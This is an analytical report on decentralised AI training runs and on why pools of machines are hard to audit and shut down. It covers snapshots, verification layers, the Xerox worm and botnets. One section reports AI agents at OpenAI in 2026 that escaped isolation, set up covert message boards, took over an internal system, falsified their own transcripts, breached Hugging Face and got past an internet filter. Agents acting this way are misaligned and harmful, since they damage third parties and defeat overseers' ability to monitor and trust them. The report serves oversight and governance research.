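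To keep the updates small, the software divided the parameters into blocks of 4,096, sent only the 64 largest changes from most blocks and rounded each of those to two bits. This made an update less than 1/146 of its full size. Lidin and colleagues report that merging took 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of training, with each participant limited to 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. These figures are inconsistent, because a compressed update for 72 billion parameters is still about two gigabytes, and downloading 20 of them at 500 megabits per second takes more than ten minutes. The connections were probably faster than stated, perhaps because the limits were in megabytes or applied to each GPU separately.

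The model performed respectably. Lidin and colleagues compared it with other models on several tests, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%, and HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. The table's computation figures are estimates that assume six operations per parameter per token.

| Model | Parameters | Trained on | FLOP | MMLU | HellaSwag |
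|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Contributed machines | 6 × 10²² | 32.7 | 70.3 |
| Consilience, from Nous Research | 40 billion | Contributed machines | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2 | 63.7 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Contributed machines | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1 | 80.6 |
| LLM360 K2 | 65 billion | One cluster | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5 | 82.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | One cluster | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6 | 84.3 |

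Covenant-72B roughly matched models that single organisations had trained in their own clusters with somewhat more computation. The comparison is loose because the models were trained on different data and one of them, Llama 2, dates from 2023. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, judged that Covenant-72B would have pleased people in 2023 or 2024 but might seem a bit old-fashioned in 2026. A large training run does not guarantee a good model. Consilience used about five times as much computation as INTELLECT-1 but did no better than guessing on MMLU.

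### Splitting the model between contributors

Every participant in Covenant-72B had to hold a complete copy of the model, which ruled out nearly everyone. Cruz, who works on a rival system, makes a fair point about the expense in *Orion-100B*, where he puts the price of renting eight B200 GPUs at about $50 an hour.

Pluralis gives each contributor only some of the model's layers, as Petals does. It trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model this way on more than 1,700 consumer GPUs. Its next run, Pluralis-8B, lasted from 14 May to 23 June 2026 and trained 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. *Agora* describes a model divided into seven stages, with copies of each stage on many machines. For each piece of text, a coordinating program picked one machine per stage, favouring fast ones and skipping any that did not respond.

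The main obstacle was sending intermediate results between stages. For one text of 4,096 tokens, a stage would normally send 671 megabits, which takes more than three seconds over a 200-megabit-per-second connection. Pluralis designed the model to keep these results within a small part of the space they could have occupied, so a stage could send about 51 numbers per token instead of 5,120, and the next stage could reconstruct all 5,120 exactly. Machines with the same stage averaged only 5% of their parameters every 20 steps, so each parameter was averaged once every 400 steps.

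Splitting a model in this way gets easier as the model grows. Doubling the width of the layers doubles the data that passes between stages but quadruples the arithmetic in each stage, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time communicating. But a larger model needs more machines, and if developers split it into more stages, each text has to cross the internet more times.

Contributors came and went throughout the run, with 669 arrivals and 607 departures. Unreliable machines did little harm: the model's training error stayed close to that of a comparison run in an ordinary cluster, and even the sudden loss of many machines caused only a brief setback. Because both runs used the same compression, comparing them does not show how much the compression harmed training. Per unit of theoretical computing power, the pool processed 63% as much text as a cluster of H100s training a model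 of similar size.

Pluralis called the run "permissionless" but kept a good deal of control, and *Agora* says the run "was not decentralized". An admission server checked each applicant's hardware, connection and software, assigned it a stage and let in about 60 contributors at a time. Of the 612 internet addresses that applied, 208 got in. Pluralis also ran 44 machines of its own, which handled the first and last stages alone and did all the averaging.

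Orion-100B, also from 2026, had the most parameters of these runs, 100 billion, but was only a test of the system. Macrocosmos, Cruz's company, split the model across 48 rented GPUs in five American data centres and stopped after about two days because of the cost. By then the model had been trained on 1.1 billion tokens. It needed two trillion by the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, which would have taken about seven years at the speed Cruz reports. While the GPUs were training, they ran about 65% as fast as Cruz would expect from the same equipment in one place.

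| Run | FLOP | Who could join | What remained central |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² | Participants approved by Prime Intellect | Admission to the run |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | Anyone with at least eight B200 GPUs | The validator's choice of updates, and cloud storage |
| Pluralis-8B | 3.1 × 10²² | Anyone who passed the checks, about 60 at a time | Admission, two of the seven stages and all averaging |
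| Orion-100B | About 7 × 10²⁰ | No outside contributors | The whole run |

Covenant-72B was the most open of these runs to strangers, but the validator still decided whose work entered the model. None of the runs was managed entirely by its participants as equals.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its scored attempts, suits contributed machines better. Most of the work is generating the attempts, which a machine can do alone even if its copy of the model is a few steps out of date. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes to generate attempts for a 32-billion-parameter model, which took four times as much computing power as the training itself. It later ran a larger project of the same kind, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

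### What infrequent merging costs

The more copies train separately, the worse the merged model gets for the same amount of computation. Epoch AI infers from experiments by Charles and colleagues (2025) that going from one copy to eight lowers quality about as much as cutting the computation by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 copies would need six times as much computation to match a conventional run. Nobody has tried anything close to 10,000 copies, so the sixfold figure is a guess.

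In Google's tests of Decoupled DiLoCo, Douillard, Rush and colleagues found no clear loss with eight learners. The two findings may be compatible, because the Google team compared scores on standard benchmarks, which can vary by a point or so between otherwise similar runs and could easily hide a modest loss of efficiency. INTELLECT-1's performance also suggests that the loss is tolerable, since Epoch AI rates it about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from around the same time that took a similar amount of computation to train.

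A 1.5-fold or even sixfold penalty matters much less than the shortage of machines. Training Grok 4 took about a thousand times as much computation as training Covenant-72B.

### Will contributed machines catch up?

In December 2025 Epoch AI forecast that training over the internet was unlikely to reach the scale of the leading AI companies this decade. The largest such runs had used about a thousandth of the computation of the largest models, but they had grown 600,000-fold since 2020. That is about 20-fold a year, compared with about fivefold for the leading models. If both rates held, the internet runs would catch up around the middle of 2031.

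Epoch AI did not expect bandwidth to prevent larger distributed training runs. It calculated that sending only some of the changes to the model, as four-bit numbers, would let a network like INTELLECT-1's train a model eight times the size of INTELLECT-1. Covenant-72B, which was already under way when Epoch AI wrote this, is seven times the size of INTELLECT-1.

The harder problem is getting enough people to lend enough chips. The world had about 15.7 million H100-equivalents at the time, and the largest single site had less than 2% of them, so in principle there was plenty to borrow. The Covenant AI network had an effective speed of about 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, some 300 times less than a leading data centre. Epoch AI used two earlier projects to estimate how far such networks could grow:

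- Folding@home at its peak could have done about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly the scale of GPT-4.
- Bitcoin, whose participants earn money, has attracted about $30 billion of equipment. The same sum would buy a one-gigawatt AI site, enough for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Epoch AI concluded from these cases that the networks could become 30 to 3,000 times as large, which would sustain the growth in training runs for three to six years. For the upper figure, it assumed that contributors could earn as much from training AI models as from mining Bitcoin. It also thought the leading companies would not train models over the internet because they can afford more efficient data centres.

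The runs of 2026 have fallen behind the trend of 20-fold growth a year. Prime Intellect published its report on INTELLECT-1 in December 2024, and Covenant AI announced Covenant-72B 15 months later. Covenant-72B used eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1, or growth of about fivefold a year. Growth of 20-fold a year would have meant a 42-fold increase, to about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The leading models have also been growing about fivefold a year, so on this measure the gap with them has not narrowed. Pluralis-8B and Orion-100B both used less computation than INTELLECT-1.

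Two runs are weak evidence for a growth rate, and a single big project could restore the trend. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), an April company blog post, describes plans for such a project on the network that produced Covenant-72B. By the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, a model that used all trillion parameters for every token would take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. At the speed Epoch AI measured in December 2025, that network would need more than four years. It could finish much sooner if the model, like DeepSeek-V3, used only a small share of its parameters for each token, or if many more people lent the network their chips.

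## Why a pool of machines is hard to audit

Runs such as Covenant-72B show how little an outsider can learn about a pool with many owners. Auditing a pool means establishing from evidence which machines are in it, who controls them, what they are running and how much they have computed in total. For a company cluster, one organisation holds the records needed to answer all four questions, though an auditor may not be able to see them or may not believe them. When many parties own the machines, each holds only part of this information.

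| Pool | Which machines? | Who controls them? | Running what? | How much in total? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company cluster | The company's inventory | The company | The company's job records | The company's logs |
| Cloud region | The provider's inventory | The provider, and the customer named on each account | Only the customer knows for certain | The provider knows what it sold each customer, but not what they bought elsewhere |
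| Volunteer project | The computers that contact the project's servers | Owners the project may know little about; the project directs the work | The project, which hands out the work | The project can add up the results it accepts |
| Open training run, such as Covenant-72B | The accounts that send in updates, which may not match machines one to one | Whoever holds each account | The validator sees the updates, but not the machines that made them | An estimate from the size of the model and its training data |

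The total is especially hard to find when a pool has several owners, because it depends on all of them. Adding it up would be difficult even if every owner were honest.

### Why a network has no single present state

Machines on a network have no shared clock, and an auditor's request reaches them at different times, so her total can be wrong even when each reading is correct. Suppose machine A holds 100 units, machine B holds 50, and A sends 30 to B. The true total is always 150. If the auditor reads A after it sends the 30 units and B before they arrive, she finds 70 and 50, a total of 120. If she reads A before it sends them and B after they arrive, she finds 100 and 80, a total of 180. In an AI pool, the units could be batches of training text that one machine passes to another, and an audit could miss some or count them twice.

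Chandy and Lamport (1985), in *Distributed Snapshots*, compared the problem to photographing a sky full of migrating birds. The scene is too wide for one picture, so several photographers have to take pictures at slightly different times, without making the birds hold still, and the pictures still have to fit together. Their solution uses a special message called a marker, which has no effect on the computation itself:

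1. Any machine can start. It records its own state and sends a marker along each of its outgoing links before it sends anything else.
2. When another machine receives its first marker, it records its own state at once and notes that nothing was in transit on that link. It then sends markers along its own outgoing links.
3. If a marker arrives at a machine that has already recorded its state, the machine lists every message that came over that link after the recording and before the marker. Those messages were in transit.
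4. Once every machine has a marker from each incoming link, the machines send in what they recorded.

If A starts the count just after sending the 30 units, it records 70 and sends a marker behind them. The link delivers messages in order, so B receives the units before the marker and records 80, which makes the total 150. If B had already recorded its 50 before the units arrived, it would list the 30 as in transit when the marker came, and the total would again be 150. The count of 180 cannot occur, because B has to record its state before it accepts anything that A sent after the marker.

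The snapshot may combine states that never existed at the same moment, but the system could always have passed through that combination. This makes the snapshot reliable for checking facts that stay true once they become true, such as "the computation has finished". Chandy and Lamport call these stable properties. Another example is "the pool has done at least 10²⁶ FLOP". If a snapshot shows that much, the pool has done it by the time the auditor reads the result, but if it shows less, the pool may have passed the mark in the meantime.

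The method assumes that links lose no messages, deliver them in order and take a finite time to do so. Ordinary internet software can meet the first two conditions by resending lost data and putting messages back in order. The method also assumes a fixed set of machines, which is less realistic for pools of contributed machines. Pluralis-8B averaged about 32 arrivals and departures a day.

For an audit, the most important assumption is that every machine cooperates. A machine can record only its own state and the messages it sends and receives, so the auditor has to rely on B's own report of what it holds. If B reports 20 units instead of 80, the total is 90. An auditor who knew that it should be 150 would notice, but the total is usually what she wants to find out. If B doesn't take part, the snapshot never finishes. If B hides its link to a third machine, the snapshot may leave that machine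 out.

Chandy and Lamport wrote for engineers who wanted to understand their own systems, for example to find out whether programs had stopped because each was waiting for another. Those engineers could install the same software on every machine. An auditor who suspects an owner of hiding something cannot rely on software that the owner controls.

### Separate owners, separate records

Suppose a developer rents 2,000 GPUs from each of five cloud companies and merges the five copies of its model every half hour. Each provider sees one medium-sized customer who regularly exchanges data with machines elsewhere. The five providers' combined records would show a single job on 10,000 GPUs, but each provider has only its own records.

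Kryś and colleagues think investigators could detect a job split across providers from the volume of data transferred and the internet addresses at the other end, but that this would be difficult unless the providers shared information. A developer could also make the traffic harder to detect by merging results less often. Detection matters most when a developer splits a run to stay below a legal limit, known as compute structuring, but the records are just as fragmented when the developer only wanted more chips than one provider had available.

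Confidentiality is another obstacle. A company's trained parameters and training code are among its most valuable secrets, and its records may also contain users' private conversations. An inspector who can copy a model can steal it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed, therefore looks for ways to let an inspector test a model without seeing it. It also points out that inspection can conflict with ordinary security, because encrypting the traffic between chips to protect it from thieves also prevents an inspector without the key from reading it.

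The owner of a site often does not know what its customers are doing there. At New Carlisle, for example, an auditor would have to ask Amazon about the machines and Anthropic about the models. If the two accounts disagreed, it might be unclear which company was responsible. Baker and colleagues suggest settling this in advance by requiring providers to report violations, so that a provider that failed to report one would share the blame.

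When machines are in several countries, no single authority can demand all the records. The GPUs that trained INTELLECT-1, for example, were on different continents. An international agreement has a similar problem, because a country that hasn't joined could rent its chips to a developer in a country that has. Baker and colleagues think export controls could help by keeping AI chips in countries that cooperate.

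### The OpenAI incident of July 2026

A company that holds all the records may still not understand them in time. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It ran thousands of AI agents (copies of a model that carry out long tasks on a computer) and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

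OpenAI had started these agents as separate jobs. They became a pool when they began sharing results and dividing up work, although nobody had decided to create one. One agent sent about a tenth of all the work assignments on the board while it was active.

In its technical report, OpenAI describes a series of warnings before and after the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
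| 27 June | After a security alert, responders found that agents in a test were using a message board; on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, responders found that agents had taken over an internal system, and OpenAI took it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents started a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems |
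| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it |
| 19 July | A further alert led OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack |

People at OpenAI saw agents using a message board more than six weeks before the attack, and again two weeks before it. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not know about the board or realise how much the communication mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice some warnings and to act on others. The monitoring tools worked, at least in part, but the staff who saw the alerts treated them as separate problems.

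OpenAI could make the final connection only by comparing records with Hugging Face. On 17 July, it had contacted the company merely as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. Three days later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face passwords or access keys among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these because of the attack, and its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server.

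The surviving records were detailed. Two investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had 1.2 million entries from the message board, most of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. To check how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and searched for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

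The transcripts didn't include times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the order of events. They checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved for them. The first set of about 285 transcripts was also much too small, and OpenAI provided the fuller set only for their third visit, in mid-August.

Some of the evidence was false because agents had experimented with falsifying their own transcripts. METR found fake entries in over 7% of the transcripts, though all the fakes it found were small and obvious. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary that agents also altered some logs, but not those the transcripts came from. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had changed the board in any important way but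 could not rule it out.

Three people could not read this much material, so they used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models to analyse it. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the incident. It made mistakes, including missing a large amount of data for an early chart, and METR could not rule out that it had lied.

The conditions were close to the easiest an auditor could hope for, since one company owned the machines, wanted to know what had happened and helped the investigators. Even so, the published account came more than five weeks after the discovery, has gaps and depends on data that OpenAI selected. The case provides little evidence about whether outsiders could find a hidden cluster, since OpenAI knew where its machines were, but better evidence of how hard it is to know what machines are running.

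### Provider records and workload classification

Cloud providers' billing records already partly show who is using which machines, since they list how many chips each account used, for how long and who paid. Identity checks would make it harder to open accounts under false names. However, in mid-2025 Kryś and colleagues thought work on identity checks and on monitoring customers' jobs was moving too slowly to catch runs split between providers.

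A provider could use measurements such as power draw to tell whether a customer's chips are training a model or serving users, without looking at the customer's data. This method, called workload classification, might work because GPUs in lockstep training pause and resume together, which caused the large power swings at Meta's site, whereas copies of a model that answer separate users do not need to.

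Baker and colleagues see workload classification as a useful supplement but too coarse to verify most rules. A power reading might show that a customer is training a model, but not whether the model is for forecasting weather or designing weapons. Classification is also likely to become less reliable as training methods change. Decoupled DiLoCo, for example, produces fewer of the simultaneous pauses that reveal lockstep training.

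### Checking a training transcript

An inspector who wants to know exactly what a cluster did could ask for a record of the run and repeat parts of it. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a system for this:

1. While a model trains, the chips occasionally save a snapshot of the parameters in their memory, which an inspector can retrieve later.
2. The developer keeps a training transcript, a record detailed enough to show how the run produced those parameters. It could include the data, the settings and regular checkpoints.
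3. The inspector checks the transcript against the snapshots. Baker and colleagues describe how she could do this by choosing segments at random, starting from the checkpoint at the beginning of each and training to the end of it. If the transcript is honest, she should get approximately the same parameters as the next checkpoint.

Shavit's plan also includes monitoring the supply of chips, so that nobody can collect a large number in secret.

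Inspectors can catch large deceptions by repeating a small random sample of the computation. If a developer has falsified 50 of a run's 1,000 segments, an inspector who repeats 60 at random will hit at least one false segment about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰), using only 6% of the original computation. But if the developer has falsified just one segment, the same check finds it only 6% of the time.

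A dishonest developer might also construct data that makes a false segment pass the test. Baker and colleagues report that researchers have proposed further checks against this but still need better ones. Shavit's design also depends on solving open technical problems, and he presents it as a framework for research. The design deliberately excludes consumer devices, so it would not cover a pool of gaming GPUs.

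Even a perfect transcript shows only that the declared run took place. To learn whether the cluster did anything else, an inspector has to compare the declared work with the total work the chips could have done in that time. If 1,000 chips were busy for 90 days, they provided 2.16 million chip-hours. If the developer's transcripts account for only 1.9 million, the other 260,000 chip-hours are unexplained, enough to keep 120 chips busy for the whole period.

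### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues combine several of these ideas in a scheme for verifying international agreements. Companies would declare their large clusters and what they use them for. An inspector would then have to confirm that the declared work happened, that it followed the rules, that the declared clusters did no other large jobs, and that no large clusters were left undeclared. A cheat needs to get past only one of these checks, so the scheme is roughly as strong as the weakest one.

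They propose six layers, each of which could in principle perform all four checks by itself.

| Layer | How it would work | State in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of the programs and data they use | Early versions on sale, probably hackable |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips | Proposal; the strongest version needs redesigned hardware |
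| Power and other sensors | Sensors estimate the total work done, and trusted computers repeat samples of the declared work | Proposal; some of the methods are incomplete |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Established in other fields |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Established in other fields |
| National intelligence | States gather their own evidence | Already in use for other purposes |

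The three technical layers are the most precise and the furthest from ready. Chip features have come closest to a practical test. In a pilot, the UK's AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software, to run safety tests on hardware designed to keep both the model and the tests secret. The pilot showed a way to check the properties of a model that its owner had handed over, but it did not check whether a cluster was running anything else.

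Such chips may also be insecure. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 flaws in security technologies made by Intel and its competitor AMD. Engineers often cannot repair a hardware flaw after a chip is made. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100 GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Taps and sensors avoid that cost because inspectors could add some versions to existing machines. Precise results might require one device per chip, though, which would mean making and installing millions. Sensors also have a margin of error, so more chips can go undetected at larger sites. At a site with a million H100-equivalents, a 2% error would equal 20,000 of them, more than Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

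Relying on human witnesses is simpler, since large projects are hard to keep secret. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 to its Gemini models. Baker and colleagues admit that nobody knows how well this approach would work against a small, loyal team, and that there will be fewer potential witnesses as AI takes over more of the engineering. The approach may also have another weakness. In 2026, several OpenAI employees saw the agents' message boards, but the information did not reach the people who needed it.

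The main weakness of the Chandy–Lamport snapshot is that it depends on cooperation, and these layers avoid that weakness to different degrees. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) classifies 12 methods partly by whether they need the suspected party's permission. Intelligence services can work without it, although according to the paper it would be preferable for international agreements to govern their use. The owner or manufacturer must first accept chip features, taps and sensors, but these are then meant to reveal cheating even if the owner stops cooperating.

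Pools with many owners fit the scheme poorly. Baker and colleagues designed it for thousands of advanced chips working for several months, and they count scattered chips as one cluster only if a single entity controls them. Checking pools as small as Covenant-72B's would require inspecting far more small clusters and possibly people's home computers, which Baker and colleagues wanted to avoid.

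## Why a pool of machines can be hard to shut down

An inspector who catches a pool breaking the rules still needs someone to stop it. Shutting down a computation means stopping it on every node and keeping it stopped. How hard this is depends on who controls the machines and what has to stop.

Cutting a machine's power stops that machine, but a job, such as a training run, may continue without it or restart elsewhere from a checkpoint. A model is harder to get rid of because it is a file of parameters that remains after the job ends. DeepSeek-V3's parameters take up 671 gigabytes, which fit on an ordinary hard drive, and since DeepSeek has published them, no order to the company could remove all the copies. A capability, such as skill at finding security flaws in software, can outlast every copy of a model, because anyone who has the chips and knows the training method can produce another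 model with the same skill.

Stopping a job for good takes three things:

1. The order to stop, or the loss of power, has to reach every node that could continue the work.
2. Every node that receives the order has to obey it.
3. Nothing may restart the job afterwards.

In a company cluster, one operator can usually shut down the whole pool. Lockstep training makes this easier, because losing one server halts the whole run until software restarts it from the last checkpoint. But activity can also resume unexpectedly. Three days after OpenAI took a hijacked internal system offline in July 2026, its agents started a new message board.

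### The Xerox worm

Two researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory once lost control of a program that they had designed to spread across a network. Shoch and Hupp (1982), in *The "Worm" Programs*, describe a building with more than 100 Alto computers on one local network. Many of the machines sat idle at night, running a memory test, and Shoch and Hupp wanted to use them as one computer with 100 processors. Their program, which they called a worm, consisted of segments on different machines and kept itself at a set size:

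1. Every segment regularly sent its status to all the others.
2. If a segment fell silent for long enough, the others presumed it dead and removed it from their lists. One of them then took on the task of finding a replacement.
3. That segment asked one machine after another, in order of network address, whether it was idle. The memory test answered yes.
4. The segment asked the idle machine to restart over the network and load a copy of the worm.

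Shoch and Hupp took some care not to upset their colleagues. A segment could not take over a machine that was running something else, because an Alto had to accept the request to restart. The worm contained no software for using disks, so it could not damage anyone's files. People could take back their machines at any time by restarting them, and the worm would then look for others.

One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running as a test, and in the morning they found that dozens of machines had crashed. If someone restarted the memory test on one of them, the worm soon took over the machine and loaded its program, and the machine crashed again. Shoch and Hupp suspected but never established that a copy of the program had become corrupted on its way between machines, so that every new segment crashed as it started. Because these crashes kept the worm below its set size, its surviving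 segments kept trying to take over more machines.

Shoch and Hupp could not simply switch off the machines that still had working segments of the worm, because the building was large, nothing showed which machines those were, and some machines were in rooms locked that morning. But they had vaguely worried about an accident like this and built in an emergency stop. From a separate control program, they sent out a packet (a short network message) telling every segment to stop, whatever it was doing. The worm stopped, leaving 100 crashed Altos around the building. These could not receive instructions over the network, so someone had to walk up to each one and restart it.

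Shoch and Hupp then made the worms more stable. Segments exchanged more information, and a segment that kept having trouble receiving messages from the others was programmed to treat the fault as its own and shut down. A new program, the "worm watcher", monitored the network and could shrink or stop any worm that grew past a limit. After this the worms ran without trouble until someone deliberately stopped them, in one case after more than a month.

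A broken connection could also make a worm grow. If a worm had two segments at opposite ends of a cable and the device relaying the signal between them was disconnected, each segment would treat the other as failed and add a new segment, making two worms of two segments each. A stop packet sent from one end during the break would stop only the worm at that end.

### Recovery makes removal harder

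The worm's segments could not detect why a machine had stopped responding, so they searched for a replacement whether it had crashed, had a loose cable or been unplugged by an engineer. Any system that automatically recovers from failures has this property. MapReduce reassigns tasks from a worker that stops responding, Petals fills gaps in its chain of volunteers, and Decoupled DiLoCo continues with the remaining learners. A police raid that removed some of the machines might therefore only delay the job.

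An operator can still shut down a pool that recovers from machine failures. Someone who controls the program can end the job with a single command, as Shoch and Hupp did, or by switching off the master on which MapReduce depended. Fault tolerance therefore makes a cluster harder for outsiders to stop by removing machines, but leaves the company that runs it in control. Shutting down a pool becomes a serious problem if it has no operator, or if the operator refuses to stop it.

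A stop command is also a weakness, since anyone who can send it can wreck the job. Shoch and Hupp shared their network only with colleagues, but a pool that admits strangers needs to check who is giving the order, usually with a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Authorities who want to use the command then need either the key or its holder's cooperation.

### Bitcoin and two botnets

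Governments and companies have tried to stop several networks whose machines belonged to many people, including the part of the Bitcoin network in China and two botnets. A botnet is a network of computers that criminals have infected with malicious software and control without the owners' knowledge.

| Network | What the authorities controlled | What they did not control |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining in China, 2021 | Chinese law and the public electricity grid | Sites abroad, off-grid power and miners who hid their location |
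| Gameover Zeus, 2014 | Command servers in Ukraine, many domain names and the substitute servers | The infected computers and the accused administrator's home country, Russia |
| Conficker, from 2009 | The domain names it used to look for orders | The infected computers |

Bitcoin miners run machines that make huge numbers of guesses, called hashes, competing to add the next entries to the network's ledger and earn new coins. China banned mining in June 2021. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), the worldwide hash rate fell to 57 exahashes (57 × 10¹⁸ guesses) per second on 27 June. It was back to 194 by 21 December, almost its level before the ban, and reached a record 248 in February 2022.

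The way Bitcoin pays miners helps to explain this recovery. Bitcoin adjusts the difficulty of the guesses every couple of weeks to keep issuing new coins at a roughly constant rate, so when some machines leave, the others earn more. The Centre's figures imply that the network averaged about 149 exahashes per second in January 2021. At the network's June rate, a machine outside China could eventually have earned about 2.6 times as many coins as in January. These payments drew in miners to replace the Chinese machines without anyone having to organise it. Many Chinese miners also moved their equipment abroad.

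China's reported share fell to zero in July and August, then jumped to 22% of the world total in September. Miners could hardly have built so many hidden sites in a month. The Centre thinks it more likely that many had never stopped and had hidden their location behind foreign proxy servers over the summer. It gets its data from mining pools, groups of miners who combine their work, and the pools can locate a miner only by the internet address used to connect. The same data put 3% of the world's mining in Germany, where the Centre knows of no significant activity.

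Kazakhstan took in many of the miners who left China and had 18% of the world's mining power in August 2021. Power cuts late that year and a week-long internet shutdown in early 2022 forced miners there to suspend work. Cutting off electricity and communications therefore stops machines, though the world's total mining power still reached a record soon afterwards.

China had banned mining on its own territory and had no power to stop Bitcoin elsewhere, so the ban's failure was that some miners kept operating secretly in China, not that the network survived. The case is a better guide to some AI jobs than to others. Mining machines exchange very little data, so their owners can scatter them or ship them across a border and carry on. A training run would lose much of its speed if its chips were spread across a hundred places, whereas independent copies of a finished model would work about as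 well as before.

Gameover Zeus was a botnet built to survive a police operation. The U.S. Department of Justice estimates in *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware* that it infected between 500,000 and a million computers and caused losses of more than $100 million, mostly by stealing bank passwords. Infected computers passed orders to one another. According to the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that took part in the operation against the botnet, a computer that lost touch with the rest would try 1,000 new domain names a week, and the criminals could regain control of it by registering just one of them. Important commands required a digital signature, so the police could not simply broadcast an order to stop.

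The police instead took control of how orders reached the infected computers. Lincoln Daily News reports that Ukrainian authorities seized and copied command servers in Kiev and Donetsk on 7 May 2014. On 30 May, investigators from more than ten countries, helped by security companies, began redirecting the infected computers to substitute servers under American court orders. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption* says the criminals lost control of all or nearly all the active machines, but the number of infected computers had fallen by only 31%.

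The investigators broke up the pool even though most of its machines kept running the malware. They could do this because the botnet, though peer-to-peer, still depended on one group of criminals for its orders. Cutting off the leaders would do much less to stop a program that already had all its instructions.

Cutting off the person who controls a network of infected machines can leave the machines infected, as happened with Conficker, a worm that spread among Windows computers from 2008. It disabled security updates and anti-virus software, which made it harder to remove. About two dozen companies, universities and institutes formed a working group to block the domain names through which the worm's creator could have sent orders. The blocking succeeded, but *Infosecurity Magazine*'s "Conficker creator confounded, but infections remain, says working group" quotes the group's chairman as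 saying that the operation was a success "but the patient died", because millions of computers remained infected.

SecurityWeek reported around 2011 that about two million PCs had the two older versions of Conficker. *Post-mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found that nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the working group had cut off the attackers, who had since abandoned the botnet. National clean-up campaigns, such as those in Germany and Australia, had made no visible difference. The Register (2015) reports that about 284,000 of the addresses in the study also showed signs of Gameover Zeus.

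Conficker could persist without resisting removal because hundreds of thousands of owners either didn't know their computers were infected or did nothing about it. Pools of contributed AI hardware are easier to shut down in this respect, since the owners chose to join and can leave, but they may not want to if they are earning money.

### Pools that did stop

A pool is easy to stop when one party hands out the work. SETI@home ended its search in March 2020 by no longer sending out files, without asking millions of volunteers to delete anything. Macrocosmos ended the Orion-100B run after two days because the rented GPUs cost too much.

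OpenAI stopped much larger jobs in 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, it paused reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. Axios reported in August that the pause lasted two weeks. In its September post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says it also held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August.

A wider pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run had got past a filter on internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. The Associated Press connected the pause with earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional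 safeguards.

OpenAI could pause the jobs because it decided what the machines ran and whether to restart them. The pauses are good evidence that the operator of a large training operation can stop it when it wants to. They are weaker evidence about what a government could achieve against an unwilling company, and the public knows what stopped mostly from OpenAI's own account. The pauses also didn't delete any models, so OpenAI could resume the work.

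Every pool needs electricity, working chips and people to maintain them, whoever controls it. Nobody could hide an electrical load as large as that of Amazon's New Carlisle site or quickly replace its power supply. Parts also fail so often in a large cluster that it would gradually run out of spare machines if nobody repaired the broken ones.

Running a finished model takes far less power than training one. A pool of 84 gaming GPUs can hold a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. At 220 watts each, the cards would draw about 18 kilowatts in total, possibly spread across 84 homes, and no electricity company would notice. Cutting power is therefore a practical way to stop the training of a leading model, but a poor way to stop people from running one they already have.

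### The no-off problem

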